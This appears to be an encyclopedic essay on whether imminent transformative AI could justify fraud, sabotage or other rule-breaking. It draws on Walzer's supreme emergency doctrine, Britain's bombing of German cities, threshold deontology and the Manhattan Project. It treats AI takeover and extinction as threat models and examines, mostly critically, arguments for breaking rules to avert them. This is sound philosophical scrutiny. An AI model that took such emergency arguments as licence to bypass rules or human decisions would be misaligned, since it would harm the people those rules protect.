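# Emergency Reasoning and the Claim That Ends Justify Means When Transformative AI Seems Imminent

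## The argument from emergency and the terms it needs

Emergency reasoning about artificial intelligence starts from the belief that AI development has entered a short, decisive period, after which nobody will be able to change how it turns out. People who reason this way conclude that an act which morality or law normally forbids has become right, or that they may skip a debate they would normally owe one another. Some use this reasoning to justify building powerful AI fast, before a less careful rival does, and others use it to justify obstructing the builders.

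People who make this argument usually have in mind the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. A person's timelines are their beliefs about how soon transformative AI will arrive; short timelines put it within a few years. The outcomes people fear most are human extinction and AI takeover, in which AI systems take control of the world from humans. Emergency framing means presenting a situation as so grave and near that nobody can keep to the normal rules or procedures.

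Emergencies change what people may do. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a locked cabin. The political philosopher Michael Walzer uses the term "supreme emergency" for a danger so near and so terrible that a political community may break the rules of war. Nearly everyone thinks ends sometimes justify means, so replying that they never do does not answer emergency reasoning about AI. The dispute is over which conditions must hold before an emergency justifies such means, and whether they hold in the case of AI.

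### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The stakes are extreme.
2. The danger is near.
3. This act would reduce the danger.
4. No acceptable alternative would.
5. The person acting can judge all of this reliably.

The argument gets its force from extreme stakes, but high stakes alone do not make an emergency. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, and hardly anyone concludes that oncologists may steal to fund research. In an emergency, the outcome is also so near that people cannot wait for slower, more ethical methods.

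The claim that the act would work often has the least support. The need to do something doesn't show which act would help, and a person who shuts down one AI company for a month may only hand the lead to another. The claim about alternatives is also harder to establish than it looks, because a lawful course can weaken the case for the forbidden act even if it works less well. If lobbying would cut the risk three-quarters as much as a fraud would, only the remaining quarter of the fraud's benefit counts in its favour.

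The argument depends on the judgement of one person or a small group, who estimate the stakes, the date, the effect and the alternatives themselves. If they give each of those four claims a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, while the harm of the act is usually certain. Their estimates are also prone to motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. This may lead an engineer who would love to build AGI to conclude that building it is a duty, or an activist who already detests the company to conclude the same about wrecking it.

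The premise that transformative AI is near also affects every other premise, because it leaves less time to check estimates, persuade others and correct errors. The actor relies on a first estimate. A law may take three years to pass, so anyone who expects transformative AI in two will rule out legislation before asking how good the law would be. An error made in the last months before a decisive event stays uncorrected. Most of the argument can therefore depend on a single belief about a date, and an error in that belief weakens several premises at once.

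### Constraints and consequences

How much the argument proves depends on the moral theory behind it. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative. A moral constraint is a rule against certain acts, such as lying, theft or killing, that holds even when breaking it would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the difference with a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five. If the choice affects nothing else of value, a consequentialist has to endorse the killing. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing would forbid it, and many such people would do so even if it prevented five other murders.

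People who believe in moral constraints disagree about how firm those constraints are. According to McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontological ethics* (2011), Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally allowed no exception to the rule against intentionally killing an innocent person, while other philosophers would override a constraint when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. The second position is threshold deontology, which Rawling's *Deontology* describes as a ban on certain acts only up to a threshold.

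Consequentialists disagree among themselves about whether to follow firm rules. A naive consequentialist acts on their own direct estimate of good and bad results and ignores bias, error, damaged trust and the worth of firm rules. A prudent consequentialist also judges by results but keeps firm rules, because people who make exceptions for themselves usually do harm. The EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good), has an entry titled *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* that uses "sophisticated" for much the same idea. On that view, an agent should have whatever motives will in fact lead to the best acts, and these need not include constant calculation.

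Short timelines are a particular problem for the prudent version, because part of its case for honesty and obeying the law rests on slow effects. A liar loses trust over years, and a bad precedent takes time to spread. A person who expects the world to be unrecognisable in eighteen months may think these harms will never happen, but they will if the date turns out to be wrong. The other part of the case is that people calculate badly when they make exceptions for themselves. Short timelines don't weaken that part, and haste probably strengthens it.

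### A one-in-a-million chance

Large stakes can outweigh a rule. Suppose, for example, that an act would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so the act would save 8,000 lives in expectation (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument from astronomical stakes also counts the people who would live later. As Thorstad (2023) sets it out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the argument starts from a population of one billion that stays on Earth for another billion years. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. The same one-in-a-million cut then saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ expected lives, or ten billion, which is more than the number of people now living.

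With so many lives at stake, any finite weight against breaking a rule looks small. Let N be the number of lives at stake, p the reduction in extinction risk, and K the weight against breaking the rule, measured in lives. On this calculation, breaking the rule is right whenever pN is greater than K. Suppose someone considers a single fraud as bad as a million deaths, which is an extraordinarily heavy weight. If N is 10¹⁶, the fraud is still right if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in ten billion. Nobody can measure effects that small, so a person who reasons this way will abandon their rule against fraud whenever they can imagine some link between a fraud and human survival.

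If a fraud could help by one part in ten billion, its discovery could discredit the cause and do damage of the same order, and that loss is astronomical too. The size of N does not affect which effect is larger. In practice, the answer will depend on which effect the actor happened to think of.

One reply to the calculation is to refuse to give K a value. On an absolute view, a constraint is not weighed against good and bad outcomes, so no total can outweigh it. The rule then holds even when one lie would certainly save everyone. A threshold view avoids that result, but its defenders have to define the threshold carefully, because ten billion expected lives will exceed almost any threshold set in expected lives.

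Other critics object to relying on tiny probabilities. Thorstad lists several who defend aversion to risk, or who reject "fanaticism", the willingness to stake everything on a minute chance of an enormous gain. If a reasonable person may treat a sufficiently small chance as zero, that gain adds nothing to the expected value. But it is hard to say how small a chance must be before it can be ignored. One voter's chance of deciding an election may be below one in a million, and if everyone ignored such chances, society would neglect some things that matter a great deal when many people act together.

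Thorstad's own objection concerns the size of the future. Bostrom's figure presupposes that humanity survives for ten million centuries, and the risks of each century accumulate. If the chance of extinction is r in every century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r, which is 4 when r is 20% and 99 when r is 1%. With a billion lives in each century, Bostrom's total shrinks fast:

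| Extinction risk per century | Expected future lives | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-million cut |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 10¹² | 1 million |
| 1% | 10¹¹ | 100,000 |
| 20% | 4 × 10⁹ | 4,000 |

The figure in the bottom row is lower than the 8,000 expected lives among people now alive because Bostrom's scenario has a smaller population than today's. It is also the row that fits the beliefs of many who use the argument, since Thorstad cites estimates of 15 to 20% for the risk in this century. High risk lowers the value of surviving any one danger if equal dangers follow, even though it sounds like a reason to care more about preventing extinction. Low fertility may also reduce the total. Thorstad reports a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born if fertility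 settles at about 1.66 births per woman. Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he prefers many modest objections of this kind to a single fatal one.

Defenders of the astronomical figure can appeal to the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Someone who gives this a 1% chance, and otherwise accepts the 20% row, still expects about 10¹⁴ future lives, so the one-in-a-million cut is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad mostly leaves the hypothesis aside. The hypothesis comes naturally to people who think a well-made superintelligence would end the danger for good, but it is a large extra claim that the astronomical case needs.

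A person can also make the emergency argument without relying on tiny probabilities or distant descendants, so doubts about those do not apply to this version. Someone who thinks an act would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point can calculate that it would save 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people already born. The question is then whether the act would really have that effect, and how the person knows.

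### Whether a near date gives an act more leverage

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, disputes the seemingly obvious view that action now counts for more if the danger is near. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy, given a particular date for that event.

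The usual case for the early date is that fewer people are working on the problem and takeover is more likely, so each person can do more. Forethought counters that money and the number of trained researchers grow over time (the effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10 to 25% a year) and that strategic understanding improves. It also thinks others have neglected the value of the future that a rescue would preserve. For instance, the world might avoid an AI takeover in 2027 but still end up with a handful of people in control of its resources.

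Two of the authors roughly estimated this. Each multiplied together the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of collective judgement. One estimated that the future is worth 29% more if the event comes in 2035 than in 2027, and the other estimated 54% more. On these estimates, cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

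Forethought concedes that some people probably meet that standard. Researchers and policymakers who can begin direct work against takeover immediately have the most leverage on timelines at the short end of a two-to-ten-year range. Funders do better on timelines nearer 2035, and work on improving the future beyond survival probably does best on timelines of ten years or more. Forethought also admits that the same exercise on a different day could have reversed the ranking, so the structure of the comparison is more useful than its figures, which are illustrative.

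The note's advice is about careers and grants and doesn't require breaking any rules, but it is also relevant to rule-breaking. Trust, reputation and legal standing are also resources that can grow, and an act that damages them in 2026 leaves less for 2035. A person unsure which date is right has to count that loss against the act, weighted by the probability of the later date.

### How near people think it is

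Forethought deliberately left the likelihood of each date out of its comparison, and opinion on that question moved sharply during 2026. Short timelines were already common among the people building the technology. By the time *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) set out its scenario of a rapid transition to superhuman AI, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

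Several of them belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that now revises its estimates regularly. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so capable that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a one-in-ten chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

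Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They defined this as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They changed their forecasts because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. One quarter earlier, Lifland's median for automated coding, a less demanding milestone, had been 2030.

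Lifland and colleagues said they had hurried the post out "given the urgency of the topic" and that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions. They asked readers for corrections. This is a mild case of perceived imminence reducing the time for checking, and they were open about it. Nine days later, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told readers of the military news site Defense One that, according to experts, superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

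Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared several predictions, including the one-line forecast "AGI 2027", given without a definition in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in prediction, had a median forecast of 2050. It used a strict definition, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs.

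That gap exists partly because people are predicting different things. A company could automate its own AI research well before AI became expert and affordable across nine-tenths of all desk work. The timing of the forecasts may also explain some of it. The panel answered in April and May 2026, months before the AI Futures Project's November revision. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most over the previous eighteen months.

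## Britain's bombing of German cities and the doctrine of supreme emergency

After France surrendered in June 1940, Britain and its empire fought Germany for a year without another major ally. Royal Air Force (RAF) bombers were almost the only weapon that could reach German soil. Over the next two years the British government stopped trying to hit particular factories and railway yards and chose to bomb whole cities. Michael Walzer built the doctrine of supreme emergency largely around that choice. Few people doubt that the danger was real, but it is much less clear that bombing cities could avert it, or that the government had any good reason to continue once the danger had passed.

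### From factories to city centres

RAF bombers flew mostly at night because German defences shot down too many of them by day, and their crews could rarely find a factory in the dark. Webster and Frankland (1961), in *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the British official history, describe an August 1941 study in which a civil servant named Butt examined more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken in June and July. Of the crews who reported attacking their target, only a third had come within five miles of it. The figure was two-thirds over the French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and one in fifteen on moonless nights. A third of the aircraft that set out had not claimed to attack, so only about two in nine of all those sent had come within five miles of their target.

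Senior officers disputed the figures, and one suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, accepted the main point, but he and his Air Staff responded by choosing targets large enough for inaccurate crews to hit. Their planners estimated that the German raid on Coventry in November 1940 had cut activity in the city by 63%, and that six such raids would put a town beyond recovery. They calculated that with 4,000 heavy bombers the RAF could do this to 43 German towns with 15 million inhabitants. Portal told Winston Churchill, the prime minister, that such a force could break Germany in six months.

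Churchill replied sceptically that the most anyone could say was that bombing would be "a heavy and I trust a seriously increasing annoyance". Portal answered that British strategy and war production already depended on the bombing plan, so anyone who rejected it would have to find another. Churchill then reminded him that before the war the government had provided 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties and had never needed more than 6,000. He thought those exaggerated forecasts had also helped push ministers into deserting Czechoslovakia in 1938. He warned Portal against "placing unbounded confidence in this means of attack", but he continued to build the bombers.

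On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to make the morale of German civilians, above all industrial workers, its main target. Portal added the next day that crews should aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. By then Britain was allied with the Soviet Union and the United States. Later that month Sir Stafford Cripps, a senior minister, told the House of Commons that the bombing policy dated from when Britain fought alone and that the government was reviewing it.

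The Royal Navy also wanted long-range bombers, to help fight the German submarines that were sinking the ships that fed and supplied Britain. The air minister objected that bombers without special radar would waste their effort over the ocean, and that fitting it would take months. Still, Britain might well have lost the war at sea in 1942, and the navy was proposing a lawful way to reduce that danger with some of the same aircraft. So it was hard to claim that Britain had no alternative when the government adopted its city-bombing policy.

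In March, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, estimated that each ton of bombs made 100 to 200 people homeless and that each bomber would drop about 40 tons before the enemy destroyed it. He calculated that if half the bombs from 10,000 bombers fell on the 58 largest German towns, about a third of the population would lose their homes, and he thought this would break their spirit. Sir Henry Tizard, another government scientist, expected only 7,000 bombers and thought a quarter of the bombs would land on the towns. Tizard did not oppose the bombing in principle, but he wanted proof "that the probability of success is very great" before Britain staked so much on it. He was concerned with the war effort, but his standard seems even more appropriate when a policy's method is to kill civilians.

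The offensive continued until April 1945. By mid-February, the Soviet army was about 70 kilometres from Berlin and Germany no longer had any prospect of winning the war. British and American bombers still destroyed the centre of Dresden that month, killing up to 25,000 people. The planners hoped to disrupt troop movements, and Allied intelligence thought Germany might hold out until November.

### Walzer's two conditions

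In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argues that a supreme emergency exists only when a danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. An ordinary defeat, in which a country loses territory or pays reparations, does not qualify, however close it is. Primoratz (2011) explains in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that Walzer thought Nazism qualified because its victory would have meant the extermination of some peoples and something like slavery for others.

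Walzer's later essay "Emergency Ethics" describes the danger as one to "our deepest values and our collective survival". He thinks of a political community as a partnership between the dead, the living and those not yet born, so he considers its destruction a greater loss than the deaths of its present members. He can imagine nothing worse except the destruction of humanity. This is why he lets a state kill innocent people to save itself, though he would not usually let an individual do the same.

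Walzer concluded, with some hesitation, that the early bombing of German cities was justified. In his view, the justification ended once it was clear that Germany would not win, and most of the killing came after that. His view implies that a policy can change from permissible to criminal without the people carrying it out noticing any difference in their work.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, accepted a similar exemption in a 1995 essay on Hiroshima and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He based it less on the survival of a particular community than on the threat Nazism posed to constitutional democracy and civilised life everywhere. He held that Britain could bomb German cities while it stood alone and had no other means of breaking Germany's power. He thought that period lasted at least until the Soviet Union had beaten off the first German assault in late 1941, and arguably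 until the battle of Stalingrad ended in February 1943. Even with half a century of hindsight, he left the end of the emergency uncertain by more than a year, and the order of February 1942 falls between his two dates.

Governments in the middle of a war will find it harder, partly because emergency measures take time to prepare. The bomber force that Britain planned when it was desperate reached full strength when the country was winning. Portal's argument that Britain was already committed to the plan would have applied just as well in 1944.

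### Dirty hands

Walzer also claims that leaders who rightly use the exemption remain guilty. He had introduced this idea in a 1973 essay on "dirty hands". There he argued that a leader sometimes has to break a serious moral rule to protect the community, and that citizens would not want to be governed by somebody who refused. The leader ought to break the rule, but doing so still wrongs the people whose rights are violated.

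This sounds like a contradiction. Primoratz thinks we can avoid it by saying that two moral requirements conflict, one outweighs the other, and the person who follows the weightier one should still regret violating the other. He doubts that calling the leader guilty adds anything. But it may have a practical use, since a leader who feels guilty has a reason to stop as soon as possible and to tell the public what happened.

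Churchill's papers from 1945 show how hard such honesty can be. In *Minute, Winston Churchill to General Ismay, 28/3/45*, he called for a review of the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". Portal told his deputy the same day, in *Minute, Charles Portal to Norman Bottomley, 28/3/45*, that Churchill had agreed to withdraw this and write only about whether area bombing still served Allied interests. In the new version, *Minute, Winston Churchill to General Ismay, 1/4/45*, Churchill argued that a ruined Germany would cause difficulties for the forces occupying it.

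Churchill was also criticising a policy he had encouraged. According to the RAF Museum's *On This Day In History*, he had asked on 25 January whether Berlin and other large cities in eastern Germany were now "especially attractive targets", and he pressed the air minister for an answer the next day. After the war, Churchill (1946) wrote to Sir Arthur Harris, who had led Bomber Command since February 1942, that Harris should not admit to anything "not justified by the circumstances", and called the civilian losses at Dresden "unduly heavy".

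### Critics and defenders of the exemption

Some philosophers excuse the leader without justifying the act. Brian Orend thinks every option in a supreme emergency is wrong, and that a government that kills civilians to survive resembles a terrified man who grabs a bystander as a human shield. We may excuse the man because fear overwhelmed him. Primoratz replies that governments don't decide this way. British ministers and officers discussed the bombing in committees for many months, using statistics. The same reply can be made to anyone who plans an exceptional act at length and later pleads that the emergency left no choice.

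C. A. J. Coady asks why Walzer reserves the exemption for states. An insurgent group can also speak for a threatened community, and if it qualifies, perhaps a huge corporation does too, or an individual with no other way out. Each addition makes the exemption less rare, and it was tolerable largely because it was rare. Coady concludes that nobody should have it. Primoratz would extend it to peoples without a state but not to smaller groups or individuals, partly because of the difference in scale and partly because a people gives its members a whole way of life, with a shared past and future.

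Stephen Nathanson objects that people tend to see any urgent and frightening situation as a supreme emergency. Many Americans saw the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that way, and supporters of the attackers probably thought Western culture threatened everything decent in their own lives. Nathanson also wants an absolute ban on attacking civilians, because a rule that both sides can invoke so easily gives poor guidance.

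Primoratz tries to keep the exemption by narrowing it. He would allow attacks on civilians only to prevent what he calls a moral disaster, meaning the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. He excludes threats to a state's independence. He also excludes threats to "morality itself", because people went on reasoning morally even in Nazi and Soviet camps. He thinks Britain's case fails this test, and he calls the bombing of German cities an atrocity.

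Primoratz adds a third condition, which Walzer treats only briefly: the attacks must be the only way to prevent the disaster. Walzer thinks nobody can be certain of this in an emergency, so leaders must take the best advice and "wager" a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. Primoratz rejects the wager because the stake is other people's lives. He demands very strong reasons to believe both that the killing will work and that nothing else will. Given Butt's findings, it is hard to see how the British plan of 1941 could have met that demand. In a 2004 article, Alex Bellamy also rejected the exemption, which he thought rested on the mistaken strategic belief that killing civilians can win wars.

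Walzer also has defenders. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, argues that the exemption is tightly limited and fits Walzer's wider belief in the value of political communities. Christopher Toner reads Walzer as suspending one moral rule to save the institution of morality, which would explain why he sets such a high threshold. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens when the conditions that make restraint workable have broken down, not as proposing a change to the laws of war. If Waldron is right, a leader cannot treat Walzer's chapter as advance permission.

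### Where the threshold lies

Walzer and Primoratz are threshold deontologists, since they uphold a constraint until keeping it would have extremely bad consequences. Thomas Nagel and Michael Moore gave early versions of this position. In "War and Massacre" (1972), Nagel defended strict limits on what soldiers may do, but conceded that keeping to them may become impossible when the reasons for breaking them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". He thought that even then, every option might involve guilt. Moore argued in 1989 that torturing an innocent person would be right if nothing else could stop terrorists from destroying a city with a nuclear bomb.

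Larry Alexander's "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000) asks what could determine the point at which the rule gives way. If that point is 1,000 lives, torturing one innocent person is permissible to save 1,000 others but wrong to save 999. Yet if numbers matter enough to justify torture at 1,000, it is hard to see why they count for nothing at 999. Anthony Ellis had raised a related problem in 1992. If no common scale can measure a constraint against the harm of keeping it, nothing seems to make one threshold correct and another mistaken.

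A threshold also has strange effects just below it. Suppose torture is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 people, and 999 are trapped in a building that only torture would reveal how to open. Torture is forbidden, so they die. If one more person wanders in, it becomes permissible and all 1,000 live. The 999 therefore have reason to hope that a stranger joins them, and a rescuer who wants permission to act has a reason to put one there. The threshold is easier to reach in politics, where the number of people at risk is an estimate. Anyone who already favours a forbidden act only has to raise the forecast of harm until it passes the threshold.

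One reply is that many useful thresholds have no exact location. No particular grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, but heaps still exist, and a voting age of 18 is not absurd just because nothing special happens on that birthday. Vagueness does not remove the temptation to exaggerate, though, and may make it worse, since it is easier to claim that a vague line has been crossed.

Another reply removes the sudden jump by giving the constraint a very large weight and counting the harm of obeying it, starting with the first life lost. The balance then shifts gradually, so moving from 999 lives to 1,000 changes little. A defender can also give different rules different weights, so that a lie needs much less justification than a killing. But astronomical stakes can outweigh any finite weight. A threshold deontologist who wants protection from such stakes has to keep something like a real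 barrier and accept odd results near it.

Alexander's critics can also point to extreme cases in which an absolute rule is hard to defend. Primoratz imagines telling a people who face extermination, and can stop it only by forbidden means, that they must accept their fate because an exception might encourage unjustified ones later. He doubts that this would be a good reason for them to die. He thinks warnings about a slippery slope become less convincing as the harm from keeping the rule grows.

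### Does a 10% chance of catastrophe cross the threshold?

In most of the examples so far, people know what will happen. People who worry about AI usually reason from probabilities, such as a 10% chance that it will kill everyone. Whether such a chance crosses a threshold depends on how the threshold accounts for risk.

The simplest method multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. If a constraint gives way at a million deaths, a 10% chance of eight billion deaths far exceeds the threshold, because it amounts to 800 million expected deaths. But a one in 8,000 chance also meets it, and many people would put the risk of human extinction from nuclear war or engineered disease at least that high. By this method, the world has been in a supreme emergency for decades, and the rules that the threshold was meant to protect no longer bind anyone with a plausible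 plan to reduce the risk.

A second method sets a separate minimum for probability, so the danger must be likely as well as enormous. Nagel's words "extremely certain" suggest such a minimum, and a 10% danger would not meet it. That seems too strict in some cases, since very few people would object to one small lie that would certainly remove a 10% chance of extinction.

The lie seems acceptable because it is sure to work, and the probability of the danger alone doesn't account for whether a plan will work. Suppose someone believes the danger of extinction is 10%, and their plan has a 1% chance of removing it. The plan prevents extinction only if the catastrophe was coming and the plan succeeds, which is 0.1 × 0.01, or one case in a thousand. In the other 999, its victims suffer for nothing. The plan still saves eight million lives in expectation, which is a very large number. Primoratz's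 standard would forbid it if it involved killing civilians, however large the danger, because nobody has strong reasons to expect the plan to work.

His standard has a drawback too, since it could require a community to accept destruction when a forbidden act offered a 30% chance of escape. People who find that unbearable will side with Walzer, who thought that leaders in such a position have to gamble. The two men disagree partly about whether the community in danger or the outsiders it would harm should bear the risk of a mistake.

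In "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith identify a deeper problem. They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. An onlooker can stop the skier only by shooting. An absolutist might allow the shot if the skier is trying to kill the ten and forbid it if the skier is innocent, but the onlooker cannot be sure which is true. Requiring certainty would rule out almost every act of defence, so the absolutist has to say how sure the onlooker must be before shooting.

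Suppose the theory permits shooting a skier only if the onlooker is at least 95% sure that he is guilty. Two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people, and the onlooker is 96% sure that each is guilty. The theory therefore permits each shot considered alone. But if the two cases are independent, the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so the theory forbids shooting both.

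The same thing can happen with risks from technology. Suppose a rule lets each company run up to a 5% risk of catastrophe, and twenty companies each run an independent risk of 1%. Every company complies, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, which is more than the rule allows any single company to impose.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that constraints protect each person separately. The onlooker owes each skier a certain standard of proof and has met it for both, so there is no further question about the pair. This reply works quite well for the skiers but helps less with the twenty companies, because the same people are exposed to all twenty risks and each of them can object to the total risk.

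Another answer applies the limit to the total risk from a whole course of conduct. To keep that total under 5%, the twenty companies could run an average risk of only about 0.25% each. Somebody then has to decide how to divide the allowance and what to do about a twenty-first company, and no company can work that out by looking only at its own conduct.

People who claim an emergency exemption must similarly choose whether to justify each act separately or all of them together. No single raid in 1942 could have saved Britain, so a defender has to justify the whole campaign. But that justification can also excuse raids that would fail any test of their own, including Dresden, one of the last. Judging each raid separately would have made the campaign easier to stop, though it would also have made the first raids harder to defend.

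### Emergencies without an aggressor

Supreme emergency began as a doctrine about war, in which one side intends to destroy the other. In 2009 the philosopher Per Sandin asked whether it also covers dangers that nobody intends, such as asteroids and epidemics. He imagined poor farmers whose animals are breeding a deadly new influenza. The farmers know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. The pandemic would kill nearly everyone it threatens, and the only way to prevent it is to isolate the farmers by force or make them take drugs that sometimes kill.

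Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's doctrine would apply, since a disease can destroy a community as completely as an army can. But he also thinks the case gives a strong reason to doubt the doctrine. Because Walzer gives special weight to the survival of communities, he might have to approve of saving one small community by killing a far larger number of people, provided the deaths were spread so thinly that no other community disappeared.

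He also examines Walzer's condition that the exceptional act must not cause an even worse disaster. This is hard to check in a hurry. The scientists who built the atomic bomb had to calculate whether it might set fire to the atmosphere, and their answer could have been wrong.

Orend proposed five rules for a community in a supreme emergency. It should act only as a last resort, announce what it intends to do, appeal for outside help, aim only at survival, and have a reasonable chance of success. Orend presented these as practical advice for surviving, but Sandin points out that a community interested only in survival would often ignore them. It would say nothing to the farmers, because they might run away and spread the disease, and it would try a drug with almost no chance of working if it had nothing better. Most of the rules make more sense as moral limits that protect the people the emergency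 measures would harm.

Extinction caused by AI would meet even Primoratz's definition of a moral disaster, because it would exterminate every people at once. Other outcomes that worry people would not clearly meet it. If a few companies gained enormous power, for instance, the loss would be grave, but people could still hope to reverse it.

The requirement that the danger be imminent is harder to apply. In 1940 anyone could see the German troops across the Channel, but the arrival of transformative AI is a forecast, and respected forecasters moved theirs by years during 2026. A defender of emergency action could reply that the last opportunity to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster. This is reasonable, since imminence matters largely because it rules out waiting and trying something else. But it also makes the exemption easier to claim, because judging which opportunity is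 the last requires another forecast.

Daniel Statman, who coined the phrase "special permissions" for what the doctrine grants, observed that discussions of it usually assume a threatened community, an enemy who intends to harm it, and victims who belong to the enemy's side. The usual AI case has no such enemy. Companies that build dangerous systems may be reckless, but they don't intend a catastrophe. Fraud or sabotage would hurt customers, employees and bystanders, most of whom resemble Sandin's farmers.

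They also differ from the farmers in that the danger threatens them too. Someone who breaks the rules to prevent extinction can therefore say that the act is for the victims' own good, which raises the question of why the victims were not asked. The farmers had no time to learn what was happening, but people have argued in public about AI risk for years. An actor who hides a plan from the people it is supposed to save probably expects them to refuse.

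Sandin concluded that people should be extremely wary of supreme-emergency arguments, particularly where there is no aggressor. A technological danger may also leave more lawful options than a war does. A government can order a company within its borders to stop work, whereas Britain had no such authority over Germany. Companies in other countries are harder to restrain, because a government can do so only by reaching agreements with their governments or putting pressure on them.

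## The Manhattan Project and the German bomb that was never built

British ministers in 1940 knew that a German army stood across the Channel, but the physicists who asked the United States to look into an atomic bomb had to guess what scientists in Berlin were doing in secret. They were right that Germany had begun work on uranium, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that grew out of their fear, carried on after its leaders learned this. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

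### A reasonable fear

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in America, drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that a chain reaction in uranium now seemed almost certain, but that a powerful bomb was "much less certain". Such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, so an enemy might have to bring it into a port by boat. His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. He suggested that the president choose a trusted person, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep in touch with the physicists, find money for their research and help secure a supply of uranium ore.

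The letter reached Franklin Roosevelt in October. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he set up a committee and gave the physicists $6,000, but the government did not begin a full industrial effort until the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. For two years, the United States responded to thin evidence with a cheap step that let it decide later whether to do more.

Evidence that Germany might build a bomb grew stronger. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. In *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Quinn (2014) describes a secret conference in April 1939 at which the German government started a formal uranium programme. Quinn says that leading scientists later warned Roosevelt that Germany was perhaps two years ahead. HistoryNet notes that the Germans also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water,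 which was used in reactors, after Allied raids damaged it.

In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) explains that his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that Germany needed the labour and materials for other weapons. If there was ever a race, Germany dropped out about six months after the United States fully committed itself.

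After the war, some German physicists encouraged the more flattering explanation that they had deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler. The journalist Robert Jungk spread this story in a bestselling 1956 book and later acknowledged that they had misled him, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*. The Allies had no good reason in 1942 to rely on German scruples.

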